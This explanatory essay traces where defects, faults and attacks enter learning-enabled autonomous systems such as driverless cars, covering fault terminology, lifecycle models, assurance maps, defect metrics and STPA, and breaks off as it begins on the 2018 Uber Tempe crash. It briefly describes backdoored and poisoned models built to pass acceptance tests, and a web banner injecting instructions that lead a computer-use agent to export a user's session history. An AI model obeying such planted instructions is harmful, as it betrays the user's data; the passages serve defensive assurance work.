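# Where defects, faults and attacks enter learning-enabled autonomous systems, and how mapping the lifecycle helps locate them

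## Learning-enabled systems, their lifecycle and the vocabulary of faults

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that acts without continuous human control and has at least one component whose behaviour comes from training on data. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include uncrewed boats and aircraft that taxi themselves. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary of a research programme on such machines, describes them as operating in "dynamic and unstructured" surroundings. These surroundings make the systems hard to check. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the systems will probably meet situations in service that they never met in training, and will have to act anyway.

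Assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system is safe, secure and fit for its intended use. This evidence is hard to gather for learned components, partly because a flaw can enter years before it has a visible effect. For example, an annotator's wrong label may go unnoticed in every test and first cause a problem on a public road. To find where such a flaw entered, engineers need to know the system's parts and the stages of its development, and they need terms that distinguish causes from symptoms.

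### The parts of a driving system

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing and a person steps off the kerb. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical modular design as dominant for more than two decades. A car with this design responds to the person in a fixed order of steps.

1. Sensors collect raw data. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (ranging by laser) supplies three-dimensional shape, cameras supply colour and text, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A localization step compares the readings with a stored map to fix the car's own position.
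2. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects: a pedestrian, at this spot, moving at this speed.
3. Prediction extends each object's path several seconds into the future.
4. Planning chooses a safe and comfortable trajectory for the car.
5. Control converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

The boundaries between modules vary a little from product to product. Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, has a separate routing module and splits perception into obstacle detection and traffic-light detection.

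Perception is the part most likely to be learned, because nobody has managed to write rules that describe what a pedestrian looks like. *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the documentation for Autoware, another open-source program, illustrates the mix of learned and rule-based parts. The default version of Autoware 2.0.0 is still largely rule-based, but many of its perception modules, including the lidar object detectors, already use trained models. Users can also switch on a learned planner. Control has changed least. Even in Autoware's plan for a single learned driving network, an ordinary feedback controller follows the trajectory the network outputs.

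The end-to-end design removes most of these divisions by using one trained model to turn sensor data into a trajectory or steering commands. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one neural network. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this design on the grounds that engineers of modular systems tune detectors to detection scores that are only weakly related to good driving, and that each hand-over between modules discards information the planner could have used.

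End-to-end systems are harder to inspect than modular ones. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had once preferred modules because they were "so much easier to debug". If a modular car hits someone, an investigator can check the log to see whether the person was on the object list, but a pure end-to-end car may have no such list.

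Many current designs fall between modular and end-to-end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers train end to end but that still produces explicit objects and road elements, so that software can check them while the car drives. Guan and colleagues observe that many systems marketed as end-to-end keep this kind of structure. Knowing which intermediate outputs a system records is therefore more useful for tracing a flaw than knowing whether it is called end-to-end. Ellis and colleagues restrict their study to modular systems, partly because these were more common in industry and government in 2023, a reason that has since weakened. Their other reason, that a human can tell what each part is for, still holds.

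### Training, testing and the V-model

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the development of a learned component into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment.

For a pedestrian detector, data management means collecting images, having people label what is in them, and adding artificial examples of scenes too rare or dangerous to photograph. In the learning stage, engineers choose a type of model and a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. Engineers often start from a model that someone else has trained for a related task. The trained model has a boundary that separates images it classifies as "pedestrian" from those it classifies as "no pedestrian". Engineers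 don't write this boundary themselves, and they can't work out where it lies by reading the model's numbers. Ashmore and colleagues remark that the data encode the requirements for the model, so a gap in the dataset is like a missing line in a specification.

A model can score well on its training images by fitting their accidental features, so verification needs images it has not met. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the usual precaution for safety-critical work: developers build two separate datasets, and only the training set is available during learning. (Machine learning engineers also speak of "validation", by which they mean frequent checks during training to tune the process. In systems engineering the same word means finding out whether the finished product meets its users' needs. The two trades misunderstand each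 other over this regularly.)

Even a good score on a clean test is evidence about future images only so far as they resemble the test images. Ellis and colleagues calculate that a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 16,777,216 to the power of 65,536 different forms, a number with more than 470,000 digits. Most of those images are noise, but no test set comes near covering the rest.

All this takes place inside a larger engineering project, which engineers commonly draw as a letter V. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) teaches this V-model to people who build traffic technology. In FHWA's *Systems Engineering for ITS*, time runs from left to right. The left leg goes down from stakeholders' needs to requirements and then design, and the system is built at the bottom. The right leg climbs through testing, which compares the system with its requirements, to validation,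 which compares it with the original needs. A more detailed FHWA version puts subsystem verification, system acceptance, and operations and maintenance on the right leg. Near the top left, the developers also settle the operational domain, meaning the places, conditions and situations in which they intend the system to work.

Experts disagree about whether learned components fit this scheme. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman holds that machine learning "breaks" the V-model because it is probabilistic, whereas the model requires rigour. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to the open road, where a car with hand-written software would also meet situations its designers had not foreseen. Standards bodies have meanwhile extended the V-model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds checks on training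 data and monitoring of the AI in service, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains.

For locating flaws, much less hangs on this dispute than one might expect. Ellis and colleagues use the V only as a way of sorting assurance methods by stage, and say outright that they are not recommending it as a way to develop software. They group its stages into three phases:

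- Development covers design, building and integration.
- Acquisition covers test and evaluation, before a customer accepts the system.
- Sustainment covers fielding, operation and maintenance.

The term "acquisition" is awkward because in defence usage it covers the whole process of obtaining a system, from early concepts through development to purchase and beyond, whereas in the three-phase scheme it means only the testing before acceptance. Developers buy or download datasets and trained models while they are still building, so a corrupted model from a supplier enters during development rather than in the acquisition phase. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that growing reliance on ready-made models leaves organisations more exposed to tampering.

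### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary for things going wrong in computer systems. It defines its terms around the service that a system delivers to whoever depends on it. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and "adjudged" implies that identifying the fault takes someone's judgement.

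A fault can lie dormant until some input or condition makes it produce an error. Avižienis and colleagues call this activation. Many errors go no further because a redundant part compensates or the program overwrites the bad value before using it. When an error does reach a component's interface, the component has failed, and its failure is a fault in the larger system, where it can cause further errors.

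Other standards use the same words in a different order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international glossary in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the result of that error in the software. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) notes that "error" in an older glossary from IEEE, the engineers' association, corresponds to "fault" in the 2004 scheme. "The error caused the fault" therefore makes sense under the international glossary but reverses the order in the 2004 scheme. "Defect" is a useful everyday word for one kind of fault, a flaw in something that people made or collected, such as a requirement, a dataset, a model, a program or a test.

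Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values, which gives 256 combinations. They judge 31 of these likely. The two viewpoints most useful for tracing a flaw through a lifecycle are when the fault arose and whether someone meant harm.

| | No malice | Malice |
|---|---|---|
| Arises in development | An annotator labels a pedestrian as background | A data supplier slips altered images into the training set |
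| Arises in operation | A technician enters the wrong camera settings after a repair | A passer-by alters a road sign so that the car misreads it |

The "no malice" column includes decisions as well as slips. These decisions are usually trade-offs made to save money or maintain performance, and people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong. Bought-in components bring their own known and unknown faults, and their specifications may be incomplete or incorrect. The rows are also not strictly separate, because Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance as a development process. An update can introduce a new fault into a car that has been on the road for years. Engineers call it a regression when an update makes previously acceptable behaviour worse.

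An annotator who marks a person half hidden by an open car door as background introduces a defect into the dataset. The defect's entry stage, the point in the lifecycle at which it first gets in, is data management. One bad label among a million would probably change nothing. But if annotators make this mistake habitually, training draws the boundary in the wrong place, and the detector classes half-hidden people as background. The model now has a fault, which is dormant because most people in most streets are in plain view.

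Months later, a car approaches a woman getting out of a parked van. The camera image activates the fault, and the detector leaves her out of its object list. This omission is an error, or wrong internal state, in the car as a whole. It is also a failure of the detector and an external fault for the planner, which relies only on the list. Lidar might still detect an obstacle, which would stop the chain. If nothing does, the vehicle fails by driving on when it should brake, and the collision is the consequence of that failure.

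Verification was the one good chance to find the defect earlier, because images with correctly labelled half-hidden people would have exposed the detector's weakness. A flaw escapes a stage when it passes through that stage even though the checks there could have found it. Here, the flaw may have escaped because the same annotators labelled the verification set by the same habit, in which case the detector's wrong answers would have been scored as correct. Two datasets are independent only if their errors are also independent. The discovery stage is the stage at which someone finally finds the flaw. In this example, a crash investigator finds it during operation.

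### When the model meets its requirement and is still wrong

Often there is no bad label to find, as there was in that example. Suppose the detector is required to find 99 per cent of the pedestrians in the verification images. It finds 99.4 per cent, and every label is correct, but one evening, in low sun, it misses a man on a crossing. Is the wrong prediction a fault?

Ellis and colleagues say that one can think of an inaccurate prediction as equivalent to a software fault. In the 2004 terminology, however, a wrong prediction is an error in the car's state, because the system produces it at a given moment, and the fault is whatever caused it. A search for that cause may find nothing. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) observes that a fault in a training set or learning algorithm can only raise the rate of wrong outputs. This detector's rate is within its limit, and a single miss is not evidence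 of a flaw in the data, because a model trained on excellent data would also miss some people.

Avižienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is for, rather than against its written specification. If a service meets its specification and is still unacceptable, the specification was at fault. On this reading, the detector's requirement was defective because it allowed one miss in a hundred without accounting for who would be missed or how the rest of the car would respond. The defect would then have entered at the requirements stage rather than in training. Avižienis and colleagues admit that failures of this kind can be "subjective and disputable".

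Whether a requirement for a learned detector is defective depends on the design that relies on it. A 99 per cent requirement can be sensible if the designers expected the misses and backed up the detector with radar and a cautious planner, but it is indefensible if braking depends on a single camera. Calling a requirement defective just because it allowed a miss that led to an accident would make the term uninformative, since every realistic requirement tolerates some misses.

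Car makers have a separate category for these cases. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers "functional insufficiencies", which are incomplete requirements and technical limitations that become hazardous under a particular "triggering condition" (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Missing the man would be a performance insufficiency triggered by low sun, and it could happen without any malfunction. Usage is still unsettled. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns a dirty radar cover to ISO 21448 as a performance limitation, but also lists it among "environmental faults".

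It is most practical to treat the wrong prediction as an error. The cause may be a fault in the requirement, the data or the surrounding design, which are worth checking in that order. Sometimes the cause turns out to be a known limit of the technology that everyone had accepted, and then "performance insufficiency" is the more accurate term.

### Attacks, by when the attacker acts

In the 2004 vocabulary, an attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system. It can usually do harm only if the system has a vulnerability, an internal weakness that lets the attack in. The weakness may be an innocent mistake, such as a missing check in a program.

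Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST sorts attacks on machine learning partly by lifecycle stage. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the attacker inserts or alters training samples, or tampers with the model itself, as a malicious supplier could. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters its input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. An evasion attack therefore enters only during operation, although it exploits a weakness that has been in the model since training.

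In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons training samples to teach the model to respond to a chosen pattern, then presents that pattern to the finished system. Until then, the model can behave normally. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and "testing data". Here, "testing data" includes whatever the model receives in use, not just data from a test track. In fault terms, a backdoor is a development fault that stays dormant until the attacker activates it.

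The NIST taxonomy excludes unintentional flaws and leaves conventional break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity. Applying its two stages to a fleet of vehicles also requires care, because operators keep collecting data from the road and retraining their models on it. The training stage therefore repeats with each new version, and an attacker who missed the first chance to poison the data may get another years after the customer accepted the system.

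## Mapping assurance methods onto the lifecycle

Because flaws can enter at any stage, engineers have to decide which checks to run at each one. To address this, Ellis and colleagues mapped assurance methods onto their three phases and posted the result around New Year 2023. They wrote it for acquisition professionals, who buy autonomous systems for governments and plan how to test them.

### The methods in each phase

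The map has five groups of development methods:

- AI safety research tries to make a system do what its designers intended without harming anyone. Most of this work concerns simulated agents, so it may not carry over to physical robots.
- Learning from human feedback relies on a person's judgement where a goal is hard to write down. The person demonstrates the task, takes over when the machine goes wrong, or ranks its attempts afterwards.
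- Uncertainty estimation measures how unsure a model is, and why. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as developers collect more data. Aleatoric uncertainty, like that of a coin toss, doesn't.
- Cost-sensitive learning penalises some mistakes more than others, so that training treats a missed pedestrian as worse than a needless stop.
- Formal methods prove that a mathematical model of the system meets a specification, or construct a controller directly from the specification. A guarantee for one environment may not hold in another, and the calculations become unmanageable for large systems.

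The acquisition methods are standards, ordinary software testing, automated test generation and metrics. Under standards such as UL 4600, a developer argues from evidence that a vehicle is safe. A search-based test generator runs the vehicle through mission scenarios, scores its performance in each, and uses the scores to look for scenarios on the boundary between success and failure. One metric, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's internal units that a test set activates. Researchers introduced it as a counterpart to the share of program code that tests exercise, but later work found it insufficient.

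Sustainment has only two groups of methods, runtime monitoring and resilience engineering. In runtime monitoring, a program checks during operation whether the vehicle stays within specified limits. Resilience engineering aims to keep a damaged or disturbed system working. For example, a robot whose camera is covered in dust could estimate its position from its own movements instead of navigating by sight.

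A method's place on the map is a suggestion about when to use it first, because the borders between phases are loose. Formal verification appears under development, but Ellis and colleagues think it may suit acquisition better, and they acknowledge that the standards listed under acquisition may apply in every phase.

The map also distinguishes between testing the whole system, a learned component and a traditional component. Mission success is a sensible measure for a whole vehicle, but a learned component needs measures such as how well it copes with unfamiliar surroundings. White-box methods, which require the source code or a model of the system, work better on components. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, and are often better for whole systems. However, a black-box test of a whole car may show that it brakes late without showing which component is responsible. Even with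 white-box access, a buyer who receives a trained model without its training data can't check the training images for wrong labels.

Ellis and colleagues conclude that most research has gone into development, and that acquisition and sustainment need more. They base this on the number of references in each part of their paper, which is a rough guide at best. The development part cites 26 works, the acquisition part 24 and the sustainment part 10. These counts suggest a shortage of work on sustainment, at least up to 2022. They show a gap between development and acquisition only if one excludes the eight acquisition references that are standards or similar frameworks.

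### Adding the flaws

Ellis and colleagues say their arrangement helps engineers to consider "potential sources of defects, faults, and attacks" systematically. They map methods but don't list those sources stage by stage, so anyone who wants to use the map to locate flaws has to supply that list. The middle column below gives examples of what can enter in each phase.

| Phase | What can enter | Methods on the map that might expose it |
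|---|---|---|
| Development | A missing requirement, a wrong label, poisoned data, a badly chosen reward, a coding bug, a tampered model from a supplier | Uncertainty estimation and formal verification, then search-based tests, then runtime monitoring |
| Acquisition | Test scenarios that omit part of the operational domain, an inaccurate simulator, a pass mark set too low | Metrics for the quality of a test set, then runtime monitoring |
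| Sustainment | A badly calibrated sensor, an altered road sign, a faulty update | Runtime monitoring, resilience engineering, and a repeat of the acquisition tests after each update |

The completed table shows where assurance is weak. For instance, it includes no method for checking where training data came from, so poisoned data could be detected only through the model's behaviour. Flaws in the acquisition tests are also hard to catch, because the methods that would normally catch a flaw in acquisition are themselves flawed.

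With both columns in place, an engineer can work backwards from a failure:

1. Find the component whose output first went wrong, using any logs of intermediate outputs.
2. List everything people made or collected that shaped this output, including the requirement, the training data, the model, the code and the settings.
3. Look for the earliest item on the list that contains a flaw, then correct it, rebuild the component and replay the situation. If the wrong output disappears, the item was probably a cause. (Retraining changes a network in many small ways, so one successful replay isn't proof.)
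4. For each later stage, note which checks the developers ran and whether any of them could have exposed the flaw. Each stage with such a check is an escape.

The result is a pair of stages, one for entry and one for discovery, along with the escapes in between.

### Counting entries and discoveries

A project that records the stage where each flaw entered and the stage where it was found can put the counts in a grid, where n(i,j) is the number of flaws that entered at stage i and were found at stage j. *Defect Removal Metrics*, teaching material for software engineers from the Rochester Institute of Technology, derives two measures from such a grid.

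- The containment of stage i is n(i,i) divided by the sum of n(i,j) over every j. It is the share of the flaws entering at a stage that people found before the stage was over.
- The removal efficiency of stage j is the number of flaws found at j, divided by the number present at j that people found then or later. The top of the fraction is the sum of n(i,j) over all i up to j. The bottom is the sum of n(i,k) over all i up to j and all k from j onwards.

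Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Entered in | Found in development | Found in acquisition | Found in sustainment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 36 | 15 | 9 | 60 |
| Acquisition | – | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Of the 60 flaws introduced in development, 36 (60%) are caught there. The other 24 pass into acquisition, where 10 more are introduced, making 34 known flaws. Testers find 15 of the old flaws and 6 of the new ones, so acquisition removes 21 of the 34, or about 62%. The remaining 13 turn up in service.

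Low scores on the two measures call for different remedies. Low containment in development means designers and data teams are missing their own mistakes, and better reviews of labels or requirements might help. Low removal efficiency in acquisition means the tests are weak, wherever the flaws originated. RIT also warns that when a test phase finds many flaws, many more usually remain, which many managers would find counter-intuitive. It advises reporting raw counts along with percentages, because a grid from a single project often has only a few flaws in each cell.

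The biggest weakness is that the grid contains only flaws that somebody has found. If the invented system has 20 more dormant development flaws, the true containment of development is 36 of 80, or 45%, and acquisition has removed only 21 of 54, or 39%. Nobody can calculate these figures until rare conditions have activated the flaws one after another, which takes years and is too late to help the project.

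Worse, an operator can get better numbers by not looking for flaws in service. If nobody in the example had looked, the 13 late discoveries would be missing from the grid. Containment in development would rise to 36 of 51, about 71%, just above the 70% that RIT calls very good. Acquisition would appear to have removed 21 of 21. The last stage in any such grid scores 100% because there is no later stage in which to find what it missed.

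Learned components also make it hard to say what counts as one flaw. If an annotator mislabels 10,000 half-hidden pedestrians out of habit, the project could record one flaw or 10,000, and the percentages would be very different. Counting the habit as one flaw seems more sensible, because the team would correct the habit, but a project has to choose a rule and apply it consistently.

The formulas suit flaws that don't change while engineers search for them, but attackers can adapt. An attacker who knows the acceptance tests can design a backdoor to pass them, so a removal efficiency of 62% for accidental flaws is no guide to the chance of catching a backdoor. Attackers also invent new techniques after release, which can turn a property of the model that nobody had reason to call a flaw into a vulnerability. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI programs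 that operate computers for their users, observes that attack detectors help only while they keep pace with changing attacks. A single percentage for "security flaws removed" would therefore be nearly meaningless, so it makes sense to keep malicious flaws in a separate grid and record when each attack technique became known.

### Classifying a defect by its correction

Even for accidental flaws, someone has to decide which stage each one came from. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, think programmers should not be asked this, because they have to step back from the repair and guess at the project's history, and their guesses vary widely in accuracy. They consider the answers a good opinion survey but not a measurement.

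Their alternative, which they developed at IBM, starts from what the programmer has just done. Whoever fixes a defect records the type of correction, choosing from eight:

- function, a missing or wrong capability that calls for a formal design change;
- assignment, a few lines that set a wrong value;
- interface, a mistake in how components communicate;
- checking, a failure to validate data before using it;
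- timing, a mistake in managing shared or real-time resources;
- build, a mix-up of versions or libraries;
- documentation;
- algorithm, a local procedure that someone can rewrite without changing the design.

Analysts then use a table to link defect types to lifecycle stages. A function defect, for example, points to high-level design even if testers don't find it until the whole system is running.

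The mix of defect types should change as a project advances, with function defects tapering off early. In one IBM component, function defects instead rose to nearly half of the total during the last period, which roughly matched system testing, and the number of defects almost doubled. This was a sign that the team should review the design again rather than test more intensively. The example is suggestive, but Chillarege and colleagues chose a component they already knew had a difficult history.

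They also record a trigger, the condition that allowed the defect to surface, which is close to what the 2004 fault vocabulary calls activation. In IBM's records for its MVS operating system, boundary conditions were the main trigger of memory-corruption defects. Timing accounted for only 12.4% of them, although many people at the company had believed it triggered most. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions was therefore a better use of effort than testing on many hardware configurations. If the triggers seen in service differ from those seen in testing, the test environment probably lacks some of the conditions found in service. For a driverless car, repeated failures in low sun would suggest that the testers had rarely driven at dusk.

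*Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification* adapts the scheme to mobile robots, whose developers sometimes fix a defect quickly and forget it, so new designers repeat the mistake. Defects in learned components are harder to classify because developers usually correct them by adding data and retraining, whether the original flaw was in the requirement, the choice of images or the labels. "Retrained the model" is therefore almost useless as a defect type. A record of how the data changed would be more informative. Corrected labels point to a flaw in labelling, and new images of a condition already within the operational domain point to one in data collection. If the team first had to add the condition to the operational domain, the flaw was in the requirements.

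This is still a judgement, but a colleague can look up the change it is based on. The objection by Chillarege and colleagues is strong against grids filled in from memory but much weaker against grids filled in from repair records.

### Finer and longer lifecycles

Three phases are too coarse for tracing a flaw in a learned component, because collecting data, labelling it and training on it all fall within development. Several other schemes divide the work more finely. The simplest is the four-stage lifecycle of Ashmore and colleagues. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adds two safety stages before these four. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the scheme for car makers. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) combines that standard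 with AMLAS and two older car standards. The study of computer-use agents by Chen and colleagues comes from outside robotics but is the closest to a finished map of flaws.

| Scheme | Stages |
|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | Data management, model learning, model verification, model deployment |
| AMLAS | Safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification, model deployment |
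| Priyadershi and colleagues | Hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, model verification, runtime monitoring, incident investigation |
| Chen and colleagues | Creation, deployment, operation, maintenance |

Ashmore and colleagues include returns to earlier stages in their lifecycle. If a model falls short in verification, engineers go back to data management or model learning, and they use the details of the verification result to decide which activities to repeat. Making that decision is partly a matter of locating the flaw. Ashmore and colleagues also set criteria for what each stage should produce, including datasets.

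AMLAS gives investigators a written record to follow. At the end of each stage, engineers write an argument that connects their evidence to a claim about safety, and together these arguments form a safety case for the learned component. In one example from the guidance, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. This wording can't be applied directly to a neural network, so engineers translate it into a limit on the size of the boxes the network draws around pedestrians. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

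Suppose a car with this detector misjudges where a pedestrian is standing. If the box was too large, the investigator should look at the data and the training. If the box was within the limit and the car still misjudged the position, the fault may be in the translation, which extra data would not have fixed.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and its argument explicitly assumes that the safety requirements handed down to that component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave this assumption to be justified in the safety case for the whole system. An engineer could therefore complete all six stages faithfully without finding a flaw in the system's requirements. The method also concentrates on models trained in advance on labelled data. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* criticises it for relying on manual work and for not fully dealing with systems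 that keep learning in service.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Its most useful part for tracing flaws is a cause-and-effect chain that Priyadershi and colleagues quote. A triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which produces an "AI error" that can spread through the system. The chain is nearly the same as the one in the 2004 vocabulary, except that it also covers a model that falls short without containing a fault. The standard requires safety analysts to identify these errors, faults and insufficiencies.

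The popular tools for explaining models don't produce such chains. The widely recommended SHAP returns a list of inputs ranked by influence, and Priyadershi and colleagues point out that even a better ranking would not be a sequence of causes. Causal models can represent such a sequence. The group fitted one to results from 1,996 real driving clips whose images they had disturbed in seven ways. It linked brightness, darkness and random noise to changes in the car's path, but not fog, rain, motion blur or blocked sensors. When they trained a program to diagnose the disturbance from signals further along the chain, it was right about 30% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 30.8%. Locating a cause automatically from its downstream effects looks like a hard research problem, so for now people with good records have to do it.

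Chen and colleagues list, for each of their four stages, the risks that can first enter there and the earliest controls that could still help. In creation, a reward for finishing quickly can teach an agent to skip confirmation, and the earliest control is better design of rewards and data. In deployment, an administrator may grant permissions that are too broad, and the control is to grant only those the task needs. A second table starts from symptoms. For a sudden change in an agent's behaviour after an update, for example, it lists maintenance and the differences between versions as the places to look.

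Chen and colleagues' rule for assigning a problem to a stage is less satisfactory, because it selects the earliest stage at which the problem was introduced "or could still have been constrained", and these can be different stages. In one of their examples, an agent has to download an invoice from a website, where a malicious banner tells it to export the user's whole session history. The agent has permission to upload files without approval. The attack enters during operation, but the excessive permission dates from deployment, so a single label would omit one of these facts. An investigator should record the attack and the vulnerability separately, each with its own entry stage, and also note the earliest possible control. Chen and colleagues call the framework heuristic and warn against reading it as a formal causal model.

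### The objection that machine learning goes in circles

Developers of learned components rarely finish one stage and move on to the next. They train a model, find a weakness, collect more data and train again, perhaps hundreds of times. A critic might say that, because the stages repeat so often, knowing a defect entered in data management is little help in locating it.

The schemes above already allow for repetition. In AMLAS, a finding at any stage can send engineers back to any other. A stage is better understood as a kind of work than as a period in the calendar, since engineers may label data many times. Repetition does require a version number, however. RIT presents its grid a second time with six increments of a product in place of the usual phases, and the formulas work unchanged. For a learned component, engineers need to record both the stage and the version. If a wrong label enters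 during data management for version 3 and a tester notices its effect in version 7, four rounds of checks have missed it.

However, splitting each stage by version spreads the same flaws over many more cells. Most cells will contain one flaw or none, so percentages soon become uninformative. Retraining can also remove a flaw by accident, for example when a new batch of images outweighs bad labels that nobody had noticed. The grid has no cell for a flaw that disappears before anyone discovers it.

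The objection is strongest for a system that learns continuously while it operates. Such a system has no natural versions, and may respond differently to the same input from one day to the next. Engineers could save regular snapshots and treat each as a version. Without snapshots, they may be unable to reproduce an error, let alone trace it.

### The objection that accidents come from interactions

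The other, more fundamental objection is that searching for the stage at which a flaw entered assumes there was a flaw in a particular thing at a particular time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that accidents in complex systems often have no such origin, because every component can meet its specification while the components together do something dangerous. The AMLAS guidance illustrates the kind of thinking Leveson opposes with a diagram that links a machine learning failure to a hazard by a straight chain of events, though Hawkins and colleagues label it as simplified.

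Leveson's alternative is systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The drawing can include human supervisors, managers and regulators as well as machines. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

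- The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives the command when it is dangerous.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, the analysts work out scenarios that could produce each unsafe command, including those in which nothing has broken.

Suppose a perception team wants fewer false alarms, so its detector reports a pedestrian only after three consecutive images agree, but the planning team assumes that reports arrive immediately. The car brakes a fraction of a second late, even though both components pass their tests and an engineer checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. A late brake command is one of the standard possibilities that analysts consider in STPA, and tracing it back through the feedback would lead them to the detector's delay.

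The lifecycle approach can account for this case. The two teams lacked a shared timing requirement, an omission that entered when the designers specified the interface. Integration testing could have revealed it. STPA therefore belongs on the map, chiefly in early development and again after any major change. It helps to discover which interactions are dangerous, and a lifecycle record shows when each became possible and which checks failed to detect it. The whole-system level in the map by Ellis and colleagues is a reminder to look for such interactions, although STPA isn't among the methods they list.

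Some problems are hard to assign to a single stage. Suppose the planning team's assumption was true when it was made, and the three-image rule arrived two years later in an update. Neither the old planner nor the new detector is defective on its own. One could date the flaw to the update, which created the dangerous combination, or to the original design, because nobody wrote the assumption down. Recording both is more honest than choosing one, although the grid's totals will then no longer match the number of problems. Leveson's argument therefore rules out requiring exactly one entry stage per accident. It does not show that entry stages are useless, since the engineers in this example would want to repair both their update process and their documentation.

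### Whether mapping finds more flaws

No published study appears to have measured whether teams that map flaws and methods onto the lifecycle find more flaws than teams that don't. Ellis and colleagues left a case study of their map to future work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component for automatic emergency braking. The AMLAS process yields 34 documents as safety evidence, but a team could produce all of them without catching anything that ordinary testing would have missed.

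The nearest evidence comes from conventional software. Nichols, McHale and colleagues studied 35 projects in avionics, business intelligence and design automation in *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows* (2018). The teams logged more than 73,000 defects and recorded the phases in which defects entered and left their products. Tracking defects by phase is therefore feasible on a large scale, at least for disciplined teams writing conventional code.

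Nichols and colleagues examined whether automatic code-checking tools were worth the effort. Quality improved modestly in all three organisations and total effort fell in two, though there was some sign that the tools displaced other checks. The comparison was partly hypothetical, because the group estimated results without the tools by setting the tools' contribution to zero in a model. More importantly, every project used the same development process, with its detailed defect records, so the study provides evidence about adding a tool to a mapped lifecycle but not about the value of the mapping.

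Researchers could test mapping directly, though it would be expensive. They could plant known flaws in the requirements, data, models and code of several similar systems, give a completed map to half of the teams looking for them, and compare how many flaws each team found and how early. Until then, the case for mapping rests on the reasoning behind it and on how well it explains actual failures. Accident reports can't provide the missing percentages, because they mostly cover flaws that escaped and seldom those that reviewers caught early. But they can often show where a particular flaw entered and which checks it passed before deployment.

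## Requirements: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) calls it the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

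The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It misclassified Herzberg repeatedly, but it responded to each wrong classification as Uber had designed it to. Most of the flaws were therefore in what Uber required the system to do.

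### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was on its second lap of a test route, travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was walking from left to right across a road with street lighting but no crosswalk. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar 0.4 seconds later. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
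|---|---|---|
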